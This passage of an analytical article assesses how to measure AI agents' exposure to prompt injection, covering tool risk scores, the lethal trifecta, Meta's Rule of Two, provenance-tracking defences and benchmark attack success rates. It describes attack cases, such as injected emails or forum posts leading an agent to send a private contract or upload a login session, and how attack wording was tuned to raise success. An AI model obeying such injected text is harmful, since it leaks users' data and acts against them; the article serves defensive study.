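Ranking the methods by these counts gives roughly the right order, but the size of a reduction doesn't indicate how many attacks it prevents. Cutting the number of dangerous tools by 90% prevented no attacks, while the small cut from 0.20 to 0.18 prevented all the remaining ones. The outcome depended on whether the particular tool the attacker wanted was available when the model read the injection.

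The results also describe a worst case, because Iyer and Babu replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every injection it could. When they repeated the last two conditions with seven real models, every model scored exactly 25% and 0%. The 25% equals the share of test tasks (20 of 80) in which they had built a dangerous shortcut, so it reflects the design of the tasks and can't be used to compare the models.

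In the email assistant, the inbox, web and file tools only read, so each scores 0, and the send tool scores 4. Removing the file tool leaves the total at 4, even though nobody could steal the contract without it. Adding a tool that moves messages between folders raises the total to 5, although this does not help a thief. The web tool's score of 0 is also too low, because that tool can send data out. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their tiers do not capture tools that are harmless alone but may be dangerous in combination.

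Unauthorised exposure is more useful because it depends on the task. If the user asks only for a summary, nobody has confirmed a recipient, so an available send tool adds 1. Hiding the tool reduces the figure to 0 and prevents theft by email. But a score of 0 means little if authorisation is easy to obtain. In the test tasks where the user asks for a reply, reading the message confirms the recipient, so the send tool becomes available just after the model has read whatever the sender wrote. Iyer and Babu require the confirmation to come from the message's verified details, not its text. When they allowed injected text to forge it, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

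### Four factors for each interface

A more ambitious formula includes the chance that an attack works, which Manadhata and Wing had set to 1. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, studied an assistant that people run on their own computers, in which several agents can propose actions. They define its attack surface as

A = Σ P × I × γ × λ

with the sum running over interfaces such as network ports, the places where users install skills and the connections to tools.

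| Factor | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| P | Probability that an attack through the interface succeeds | Repeated trial attacks by an attacker of fixed ability |
| I | Impact | The share of resources, credentials and other objects that the attack can reach |
| γ | Privilege after the attack divided by privilege before it | Records of the system's state, scored by its credentials and available actions |
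| λ | Persistence | The expected time before a fix or update closes the opening |

Measuring P by experiment is an improvement, but the other factors are harder to interpret. All four must lie between 0 and 1, but any attack that increases the system's privilege makes γ greater than 1, so the value of γ depends on a rescaling that the definition doesn't specify. λ is a length of time, so it must also be divided by some maximum.

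γ also fits prompt injection poorly. When the email assistant sends the contract to a stranger, it uses only powers that it already had. Its privilege is the same before and after, so γ is 1 before any rescaling, just as it would be for an ordinary summary. The formula would register an attack that installs a new tool, but the typical injection misuses the existing ones.

Jamshidi and colleagues do not publish the value of A for OpenClaw or the factors for any interface. They do report its entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread over the interfaces. Entropy rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under prompt injection, but this does not show that exposure rose, because entropy does not depend on the size of the total. Two interfaces that contribute equally have an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), whether each contributes 0.01 or 0.5.

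The formula for several agents has a more basic fault in that it treats each agent's total, A, as a probability. Where any one agent can trigger an action, Jamshidi and colleagues combine the totals as 1 − Π(1 − A). That is correct for independent probabilities, but A can be as large as the number of interfaces, so two agents with totals of 3 would have a combined attack surface of −3.

### Does adding agents multiply the risk?

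The study's main experimental finding does not depend on that formula. When OpenClaw acted if any one agent proposed the action, the probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested a majority rule, which required at least half of the agents to propose the action. The table compares their figures with those expected if each agent failed independently 24% of the time.

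| Agents | Any-agent rule, reported | Any-agent rule, if independent | Majority rule, reported | Majority rule, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The any-agent figures are almost exactly what we would expect if the agents failed independently. If each agent resists with probability 0.76, all seven resist with probability 0.76⁷, or about 0.15, so at least one fails with probability of about 0.85. As Jamshidi and colleagues say, the attacker has seven chances instead of one, and the models are no weaker than before.

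The agents were surprisingly independent, since copies of one model that read the same injected text should tend to fail together. If they always did, seven agents would be no more exposed than one. The 0.86 figure therefore shouldn't be applied to another system without checking how often its agents fail on the same attacks.

The majority figures are difficult to reconcile with the rest. If agents fail independently, a majority rule should make seven agents safer than one, but the reported risk doubles. Agents that tend to fail together could explain some increase, but not this much. If each of seven agents fails 24% of the time, an average of 1.68 agents fail per trial. If four or more failed in 48% of trials, those trials alone would bring the average to at least 1.92. A majority can therefore fail in at most 42% of trials, however the failures are related.

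Sampling error may account for part of the gap. The single-agent figure may also understate how vulnerable the agents were, since the study separately reports rates of 0.31 to 0.37 for the three models it used. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the majority figures are weak evidence of how much a voting rule helps.

### Why contributions do not add

Even the any-agent result does not support adding up exposures, because seven times 0.24 is 1.68, which cannot be a probability. The problem is worse when the parts do different things. Consider three limited versions of the email assistant:

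- One reads the user's files and sends email, but takes in no text from outsiders. A stranger has no way to address it.
- Another reads strangers' emails and the user's files, but cannot send anything or fetch web pages. An injection can spoil the summary, but the contract stays where it is.
- The last reads strangers' emails and sends email, but cannot open files. A stranger might make it send junk, but not the contract.

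The user might tolerate any of these limited versions, but combining all three capabilities creates a way to steal the contract that none of those versions has.

No system that gives each capability a fixed number of points can represent this, because how much a capability adds to the risk depends on which others the assistant has. Removing any one of the three from the full assistant prevents the theft, but adding one to an assistant that lacks the other two creates no risk of theft.

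Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and outside communication) avoids the problem because theft requires all three conditions. If each is scored 1 or 0, the measure is their product, not their sum. The conditions also apply to data and channels instead of tools, which matters because one tool may meet several of them. The assistant's inbox holds both private messages and strangers' text, so an attacker could steal a password-reset email even if the file tool were removed. Willison describes an MCP connection to GitHub that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read private repositories, read issues that anyone can file, and publish changes.

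The trifecta is useful for deciding which condition to remove, and Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes this approach in ChatGPT by limiting outgoing requests, but injections can still affect the content of an answer.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker might instead want to delete files or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes these cases by broadening the last condition. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

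- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages an inbox. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works without private data, for instance in a test environment. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each message before it goes out. An agent that needs all three properties must work under supervision, such as human approval.

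The properties can change during a session. An agent may browse the web without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Whether a set of tools is dangerous can therefore depend on the order in which the agent gains and loses access to them, which a count of installed tools can't measure.

Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* because it covered changes of state, but later objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can act on them may do harm even without access to private data. For example, the version of the email assistant without files could send fraudulent messages in the user's name. This version breaks the rule only if the mail account is classed as a sensitive system, and careful analysts could disagree about that.

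Human approval is also a doubtful way to remove C. Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it. Willison describes a study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers each worked through a session where one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. An analyst who assumes that approval closes an exit may therefore greatly understate the agent's exposure.

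Both tests also give the same result for an assistant with one contract as for an assistant with a law firm's archive, and for a model that follows half of all injections as for a model that follows almost none. The difference between models may now be large. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in the coding tool Claude Code. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such protection would stop a malicious software package that the agent had a plausible reason to run. If the results hold up, the trifecta and the Rule of Two will still identify possible routes for an attack, but will indicate little about how easily an attacker could use them.

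### Tracking where data came from

The two tests treat an agent as a single unit. If untrusted text can get in and private data can get out, the tests count the text as able to cause a leak. Some designs check the route between the two by tracking where each piece of data came from and having ordinary software, not the model, decide whether a tool call may go ahead.

Willison welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL, one of these designs, as a break from years of little progress against prompt injection. CaMeL separates trusted control from untrusted data and limits what each tool call may do. The agent follows a plan based on the user's request, and the text it reads can supply information but not new steps. If the user asks for a summary of new mail, the plan might be to read the inbox and write the summary. To follow a hidden instruction to send the contract, the agent would have to call the file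 and send tools, which are not in the plan.

PACE, the system that Li and colleagues built, checks every tool call immediately before it runs:

1. The software freezes the details of the call and matches each value against those it has already recorded, to find out whether it came from the user, a private file or an outsider.
2. It adds the call to a graph of data flows and looks for paths from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If there is one, it works out the cheapest way to cut it, which may mean blocking the call.
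3. Separately, it lists the effects of the call and compares them with permissions that it derived from the user's request alone.
4. It allows, changes or refuses the call, and records the outcome for the next check.

If the email assistant tried to send the contract, PACE would trace the attachment to a private file and the address to an email from a stranger. It would also find that a request for a summary does not authorize sending anything.

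This kind of tracking lets an analyst count part of the attack surface. Without it, the analyst has to assume that any text can trigger any tool. In the email assistant, outsiders can write to three sources (the inbox, web pages and saved documents) and the model can call four tools, so the analyst has to assume twelve possible routes. With PACE, the analyst can instead count the recorded paths from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect. Li and colleagues prove that no such path remains in the graph once their software has made and verified a cut. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves.

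It depends on a strict version of PACE, but all the experiments used a looser one. If the path check blocks a call and the permission check approves it, the looser version can restore the call, which may reopen the path. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injected instructions, the most successful group of attacks worked 0% to 8% of the time against this version, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% to 36% against CaMeL and 48% to 100% with no defence.

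Li and colleagues had a good reason to loosen the rules, because a rule that cuts every path from untrusted data to a consequential action also blocks much of what users want. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The permission check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of ordinary tasks. Useful work often depends on outside text, as when a reply takes its address from an incoming email.

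The count also leaves out any flow the software doesn't detect. PACE can detect an exact copy of a protected value and some encoded forms of it, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces. If the model restates the contract's price in its own words, the new sentence may have no recorded link to the file. PACE also relies on a description of what each tool does, so it misses a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere. Even a refusal can reveal something to an attacker who can observe it.

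These designs do not cover every part of the surface. According to Chen and colleagues, CaMeL does not protect an agent's memory, contain a tool that misbehaves while running or check where tools came from. None of the twelve defences they compared protects memory. A harmful injection also does not always need a forbidden tool call. Hidden text in an email might lead the assistant to describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine in its summary. The user might then pay the invoice, even though the attack would add no path to the count.

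## Attack success rates as a measure of how easily a text channel is attacked

An analyst can trace every route from a stranger's text to a dangerous tool without knowing how hard it is to write text that the model will follow. Researchers usually estimate this difficulty with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 12 of 100 injected emails get the assistant to send a contract to a stranger, the rate is 12%.

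An attack success rate could supply the effort term that access rights no longer provide. If every attempt takes the attacker the same effort and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so dividing a tool's damage potential by effort is the same as multiplying it by p. The rate also suits this arithmetic better than ranked access rights do, because it is on a ratio scale. But p varies with the model, the attack text, the software that runs the agent and how researchers define success, as well as with the channel.

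### How AgentDojo produces a rate

Many published rates come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office suite (email, calendar and files), a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread mail while the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server.

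The software puts the attacker's text where outside text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email, and the agent then works on the user's request. Hofer and colleagues explain that when the agent finishes, an ordinary program checks the simulated accounts to see whether money has moved or an email has gone out. Each pair of a user request and an attacker's goal scores 1 if the attacker achieved the goal and 0 otherwise, and the attack success rate is the average score. The original version had 629 such pairs, and Hofer and colleagues count over 900.

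A fixed program scores each run, so anyone who checks the same run gets the same result. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can carry it out at all. A successful attack counts the same whether the attacker obtains a calendar entry or the user's savings. This is acceptable for an effort term because damage potential enters the calculation separately.

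### The same text in two places

Most tests deliver the attack through one channel, usually a tool's output, and readers tend to treat the result as a property of the model. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They ran 13 models on all four AgentDojo suites and gave each agent an extra tool that the attacker controlled. They put identical text either in the tool's output or in its description. The text warned that the tool would silently corrupt its results unless the assistant first completed another step, and that step was the attacker's goal. The user's task, the other tools and the scoring stayed the same.

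The table gives the average success rate over the four suites for seven of the models.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| **Average of all 13** | **37.5%** | **31.5%** |

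The averages are close, but results for individual models differ widely. In the Slack suite, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 24 of 25 trials when the text was in the output and in 1 of 25 when it was in the description.

The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the model that was safer on one channel was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so ranking models on tool outputs tells us very little about how they rank on tool descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash is involved in 11 of the reversals, but without it 24 of the remaining 66 pairs (36%) still change order. Some reversals are weaker evidence than others. For instance, Mistral Small and Llama-3.3-70B are almost tied on tool outputs, at 32.1% and 32.3%, so their order there could easily be chance.

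Sakib and colleagues calculated how much testing outputs alone understates the attack success rate on a model's weaker channel. The mean is 9.1 percentage points, but the median is only 1.4, and for five models it is zero. Gemini-3-Flash, at 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, at 29.4, account for most of the mean. For a typical model in this group, testing only outputs would have been nearly adequate. But the two exceptions were also the only models with attack success rates below 10% on outputs, so a cautious buyer would most likely have chosen one of them.

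How easily an agent is attacked therefore depends on both the model and the channel. Suppose the AgentDojo rates applied to the email assistant, whose send tool has a damage potential of 3 on the scale from the FTP comparison. With GPT-4.1, the tool would contribute 1.65 through a hostile tool output and 0.20 through a hostile description. With Gemini-3-Flash, it would contribute 0.26 through the output and 2.24 through the description. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini-3-Flash would move most of the exposure from tool outputs to tool descriptions, even though the assistant would have the same tools and permissions.

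A defence can reduce attacks through one channel without reducing them through another. On three models in the banking suite, repeating the user's request after each tool output cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tool descriptions from the model stopped every attack through either channel, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

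### How stable is a model's weak channel?

An analyst would like to test a model once and reuse the result. Sakib and colleagues tried to predict each model's weaker channel in one suite from its results in the other three, and were right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). This beats chance, but always guessing the tool's output would have been right in 31 cases, or 34 counting ties. Direct testing takes few attacks, though. Trying five attacks through both channels and using the more successful channel recovered about 73% of what a test that ignored descriptions would miss.

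They also repeated the comparison outside AgentDojo, with four models and four simple scenarios. Gemini-3-Flash was still more vulnerable to attacks through descriptions, and GPT-4.1 to attacks through outputs. Llama-3.3-70B had been more vulnerable through outputs, but now attacks succeeded 75% of the time through descriptions and 25% through outputs. Each of these rates comes from only 40 trials, but Llama's reversal suggests that the attack success rate may vary even for the same model and channel.

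The wording of the attack may also have favoured one channel, and different wording might have produced different gaps between channels. A warning about what to do before using a tool makes sense in the tool's description, but in the tool's output it arrives after the tool has run. Sakib and colleagues found that success varied more with the combination of model and attacker's goal than with the combination of model and channel.

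Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested a much wider range of attacks on agents that work through a command line. They combined 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation, with 56 attacks hidden in places such as file names, file contents and terminal output. Across 26,220 attempts on 19 undefended models, the average success rate was 19.6%, as judged by a language model that read the record of each run. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 4.6% for one in image processing to 51.6% for one in technical writing. The software records the channel through which each attack arrived, but the published tables break the rates down by model, task and type of harm, not by channel, so they can't yet confirm or refute the finding about channels.

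Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence that the software around a model affects how often attacks succeed. They ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent program, then took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of this drop may be due to selection, since an attack that worked once might fail on a second run in the same program. Still, a success rate measured in another program may not apply to a customer who uses the model inside Claude Code.

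### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish an estimate from its estimand, the quantity it estimates. An attack success rate is an estimate that describes the attempts in one test. The claim that one system is safer than another is about a more general estimand, such as the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds. They argue that two conditions together justify comparing two systems' rates: the estimands must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

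Their examples come from jailbreaking. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success, but they generated only one response with the older method. An attack with a 1% chance of success will work at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the two rates measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

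Rates can also mislead when the estimands match, because the scoring makes mistakes. Suppose a judge, human or automatic, correctly recognises a share T of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share F of the failed ones. If the true success probability is α, the expected rate is

Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which the true probability of a successful attack is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, the measured rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks worse, though the two are equally safe. Researchers therefore need to check the judge's errors separately for each system, as well as its overall accuracy.

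GPT-5.4 has an attack success rate of 0% on tool outputs in AgentDojo and 12.6% in INFUSE. The two studies used different attack texts and goals, and ran the model in different software. In AgentDojo, the attacker wanted things like a bank transfer, while many of the INFUSE attacks asked for a small change to a project, such as an older version number. The comparison fails the first condition because we can't tell which of these differences produced the gap, so the rates don't show that the model is safer in an office than at a command line.

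A comparison within INFUSE comes closer to meeting that condition but has trouble meeting the second. The language model judge rated 12.6% of attacks against GPT-5.4 and 13.8% of attacks against Gemma-3-27B as successful, so GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer. Nguyen and colleagues also ran programs that searched for concrete traces of success, such as a changed password file. Those programs found success rates of 19.6% and 9.8%, so GPT-5.4 looks twice as vulnerable as Gemma-3-27B.

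Neither method is clearly right. The judge sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent began to follow it but left no trace, and the programs sometimes count an action that the agent would have taken anyway. Human annotators reviewed a sample chosen to include many difficult cases and thought the agent had complied in 60 runs, of which the judge had missed 24. A majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed with the annotators much better, so the judge's errors are partly fixable.

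The two rates for GPT-4.1 in the cross-channel experiment, 54.9% and 6.8%, satisfy the conditions much better. They estimate the chance that the same text succeeds in each of two places, on the same tasks and with the same scoring program. However, the comparison only supports a claim about that text, and a real attacker could write a different one.

### Attackers who adapt

In a typical benchmark, researchers write the attacks first, and developers can then adjust a defence until those attacks fail. Outside the laboratory, attackers can usually adapt by observing how a model or its defence behaves and changing their text accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaking and prompt injection.

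The success rate of a fixed attack text is a lower bound on what the best text could achieve under the same conditions, because an attacker who can choose among many texts will do at least as well as with any one of them. A high rate is strong evidence that a channel is easy to attack, but a low rate may mean only that the researchers picked a poor text. Debenedetti and colleagues described the attacks in the original AgentDojo as relatively simple and suggested adding more sophisticated ones.

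Even crude changes to an attack's text can greatly change its success rate. Sakib and colleagues tested this on some of the models that were susceptible to attacks in tool descriptions, removing one part of the attack text at a time. The full text succeeded 42.2% of the time, which rose to 58.3% without the phrase that claimed priority over earlier instructions. Deleting any of the other parts also raised the rate. Only a version cut down to the bare instruction did worse, at 21.7%. Some of the improvement may be chance, but an attacker could have gained about 16 points by trying a few versions and keeping the best.

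In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo's banking suite with four other types of attack text. The attacks succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time on nine open models. The rate for Gemma-3-12B was 100%, compared with 18.7% in INFUSE. The tasks and software also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording. But a reader who had seen only the lower figure could badly misjudge how easily the model can be attacked.

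The choice between a fixed and an adaptive test depends partly on who the attacker is. A fixed test may approximate fairly well a criminal who sends the same hidden text to a million inboxes. Someone who wants a particular contract from a law firm has a reason to study the firm's AI assistant and rewrite an email until it works. A success rate measured on a fixed set of texts makes that attack look harder than it is, possibly much harder.

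### Trials in which the agent never met the attack

The success rate can also be low because the agent never read the attacker's text. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) records these cases separately in its tests of web agents. In one attack, the user asks the agent to buy a product and to look for advice online if anything goes wrong. The checkout page returns an error. The attacker has posted a supposed fix on a support forum, which tells the agent to download the file holding the user's login session and upload it to the attacker's site.

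Some agents never reached the post. A single agent might stop at the checkout error, and an agent in a team might summarise the post without opening it. Malla and Siby count such a trial as inconclusive, or as a successful defence if the agent gave a security warning. They report the attack success rate both over all trials and over those in which the agent encountered the attack. Each row of the table covers 72 trials.

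| Model | Success in all trials | Success when exposed | Inconclusive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 70% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 77% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 32% | 0% |

Over all trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks slightly worse than GPT-5.2 and the worst overall. Excluding the inconclusive trials makes GPT-5.2 clearly the worst and reverses the order of the top three models. GPT-5.2 often failed to find the attacker's instructions, but it was the most likely to follow them when it did find them.

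Even an agent that has read the text may fail to carry it out for reasons unrelated to security. Malla and Siby examined 26 failed attacks on teams of agents that used the two GPT models. In 22 of them, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. A better organised team would presumably have leaked the file, so improving the agents' ordinary competence could raise the success rate. Similarly, in INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate according to the judge, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as robustness.

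An agent can also avoid an attack deliberately. Another of Malla and Siby's attacks leads a team of agents to two malicious sites in turn, so that the agents pass a task back and forth until the software crashes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site, and in 92% of trials it stopped and warned the user that the request was suspicious. Dropping every unexposed trial would have discarded the study's best evidence of resistance.

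The same distinction affects the cross-channel experiment. A model receives every tool's description before it starts work, but it sees a tool's output only if it calls that tool. Sakib and colleagues report rates over all trials, so a low rate on outputs could mean that the model read the output and ignored the attack, or that it never called the attacker's tool. Uncalled tools could partly explain Gemini-3-Flash's low rate on outputs and GPT-5.4's zero in 403 trials, but they can't explain GPT-4.1's results. GPT-4.1 followed the attacker's text in only 10 of 175 trials when the text was in the description, which it always received, but in 79 of 175 when the same text was in the output. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that models treat the same words differently depending on where they appear.

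For an effort term, an analyst needs both parts of the overall rate:

P(success) = P(agent meets the text) × P(success once it has met the text)

GPT-5.2 encountered the forum post in about 79% of trials and leaked the file in 77% of those, which gives the overall 61%. The first factor depends on the channel and on what the user asks for, while the second describes how the model responds to the text. An assistant that summarises all new mail will read nearly every email a stranger sends, so the first factor is close to 1. The same assistant may go months without opening a web page that the attacker has planted. Even if the model were equally likely to obey both texts, the inbox would be the easier channel to attack.

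## Time and attempts needed to compromise an agent

An attack success rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. A defender therefore also wants to know how long the agent is likely to resist repeated attacks. For conventional systems, engineers estimate a time-to-compromise, which is how long an attacker of a given skill needs to gain a given level of control. If a system takes months to break into, many attackers will look for an easier target, even though the system isn't perfectly secure.

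### A model from industrial control systems

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) proposed a formula for estimating how long it takes to compromise a computer that controls industrial equipment. The formula treats an attack as a combination of three processes.

1. The component has a known flaw, and the attacker already has an exploit for it (a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw). This takes one day on average.
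2. The component has known flaws, but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker picks a flaw, tries to find or write an exploit for it, and moves on to another flaw if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was then the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code.
3. None of the known flaws is usable, so the attacker waits for a new one or looks for it. New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average.

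The attacker's skill determines two of the inputs.

| Skill level | Exploits ready to use (m) | Share of flaws the attacker can exploit (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% |
| Expert | 450 | 100% |

If the component has V known flaws, the probability that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready is

P₁ = 1 − e^(−Vm/k)

where k is 9,447, the number of flaws then listed in a public database. The probability that the attacker can't exploit any of the component's flaws is u = (1 − s)^V. The expected time is the average of the three processes, weighted by how likely each one is:

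T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P₁)u

Here t₁ is one day, t₂ is 5.8 days times the expected number of tries, and t₃ is (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days. A novice can use only 15% of new flaws and so must wait for about seven of them. Subtracting 0.5 allows for an attacker who starts partway through the gap between new flaws.

McQueen and colleagues applied the formula to a control system in which the weakest component had 19 known flaws. For an expert, P₁ is 1 − e^(−19 × 450/9,447), or about 0.60. An expert can exploit every flaw, so the first try always works and u is zero. The expected time is 1 × 0.60 + 5.8 × 0.40, or 2.9 days. A security upgrade left this component with 11 flaws, which raised the expected time to 3.8 days. With no known flaws, the expected time would be 21 days.

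This result is useful because it differs from what a count of flaws suggests. The upgrade removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system but delayed an expert by less than a day, because the weakest component still had many flaws. The figures for novices are less trustworthy, because the paper reports 55.5 days for the component with 19 flaws, while its stated inputs give about 34.

### How well the assumptions fit real attacks

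Several inputs were guesses. One source suggested a few days for the first process and another suggested about four hours, so McQueen and colleagues chose one working day "somewhat arbitrarily". The novice's 50 exploits came from a website that offered that many, but they based the higher numbers for more skilled attackers on an assumption that the supply grows with skill. The shares of usable flaws came from one expert's judgement of 20 flaws. They also assumed that exploits are spread evenly over flaws, which they state is false, because attackers are more likely to have exploits for common software.

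The four-hour figure came from experiments in which people tried to break into a computer system. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then use standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Success was much more likely in the standard phase, and the times between break-ins during that phase followed an exponential distribution, which means the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the attacker has already spent. Engineers make the same assumption about some machine parts that fail at random, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that reliability engineering methods might work for security too.

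Later models used similar mathematics. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides a network into zones and adapts biologists' models of predators to calculate how an attacker moves between them. The method produces time estimates for comparing designs, but these estimates are not evidence of how long real attacks take.

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) covered intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, which allows for many short gaps and a few very long ones, fitted the times between intrusions better than an exponential distribution. The gaps also tended to shorten as a computer suffered more intrusions. Both findings count against treating every hour as equally dangerous. However, the time between detected intrusions also depends on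 how often attackers try and how many intrusions go undetected, so it doesn't directly measure the work a break-in requires.

*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (2018) is one attempt to fix mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original formula. But a better formula would still start from a list of known flaws, and no such list exists for an agent.

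### What the inputs become for an agent

Most of the inputs have rough counterparts in the email assistant, but few of these are numbers an analyst can look up.

| Input to the formula | Counterpart in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Known flaws in the component (V) | None that can be counted; the model may follow instructions in any text it reads |
| Exploits ready to use (m) | Attack texts that have worked on this model or similar ones |
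| Share of flaws the attacker can exploit (s) | The chance that a text by this attacker works |
| Time to find or write an exploit (5.8 days) | Time to write another email, perhaps seconds |
| Time between new flaws (30.42 days) | Time until someone finds a new type of attack text |

The first row is the most problematic. If an analyst treats the model's confusion of data with instructions as a single flaw, every agent has V = 1, and the formula gives the same result however often the model follows injections. The analyst could instead count every injection text that would succeed as a separate flaw, but nobody could list them all.

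In the formula, each failed try in the second process takes an attacker 5.8 days, but someone attacking the email assistant can just change a sentence and resend the message. If the injection fails, the user may see only an ordinary summary. A failed attempt can still hinder the attacker, because some agents warn their users about suspicious text and a mail provider may block a sender. But an attacker can avoid these risks by opening an account with the same assistant and practising on it. The attacker might fail hundreds of times in private before sending the victim a single email.

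Practicing on a private copy of the assistant also gives the attacker feedback, because they can read its answers and adjust the text of their email. When an email to the victim's assistant fails, the attacker usually doesn't learn why. The number of attempts needed therefore depends on whether the attacker can obtain a close enough copy, with the same model, tools and safeguards.

### Counting steps instead of time

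Another way to express difficulty is to count the steps between an attacker's text and a dangerous action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, define *privilege-escalation distance* for this purpose. The analyst draws a graph in which each node is a part of the agent and each arrow shows that one part can influence another. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π is the set of privileged actions, the distance is

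PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

The distance is the number of arrows on the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action. A higher number is meant to indicate more barriers. In the email assistant, a stranger's email influences the model and the model can call the send tool, so the distance is 2.

An analyst can calculate the measure before anyone attacks the agent. It also identifies complete separation, since the distance is infinite when no route exists. When a route does exist, however, the distance indicates little about the difficulty of an attack, and a distance of 4 doesn't mean twice as much protection as a distance of 2. Putting a filter between the inbox and the model raises the distance to 3, whether the filter catches 99% of injections or 1%. Drawing the model as two nodes, one that plans and one that calls tools, adds another step without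 changing the agent.

A longer route may be easier for an attacker than the shortest one. Suppose the filter lets through 10% of injected emails, and the model obeys 20% of the injections it reads. An attack by email then succeeds 2% of the time. Suppose also that the assistant reads the attacker's web page, which is unfiltered, only 5% of the time. The model still obeys 20% of the injections it reads, so an attack through the page succeeds 1% of the time. The web route is shorter by unweighted distance, with two steps instead of three, but the email attack is twice as likely to succeed.

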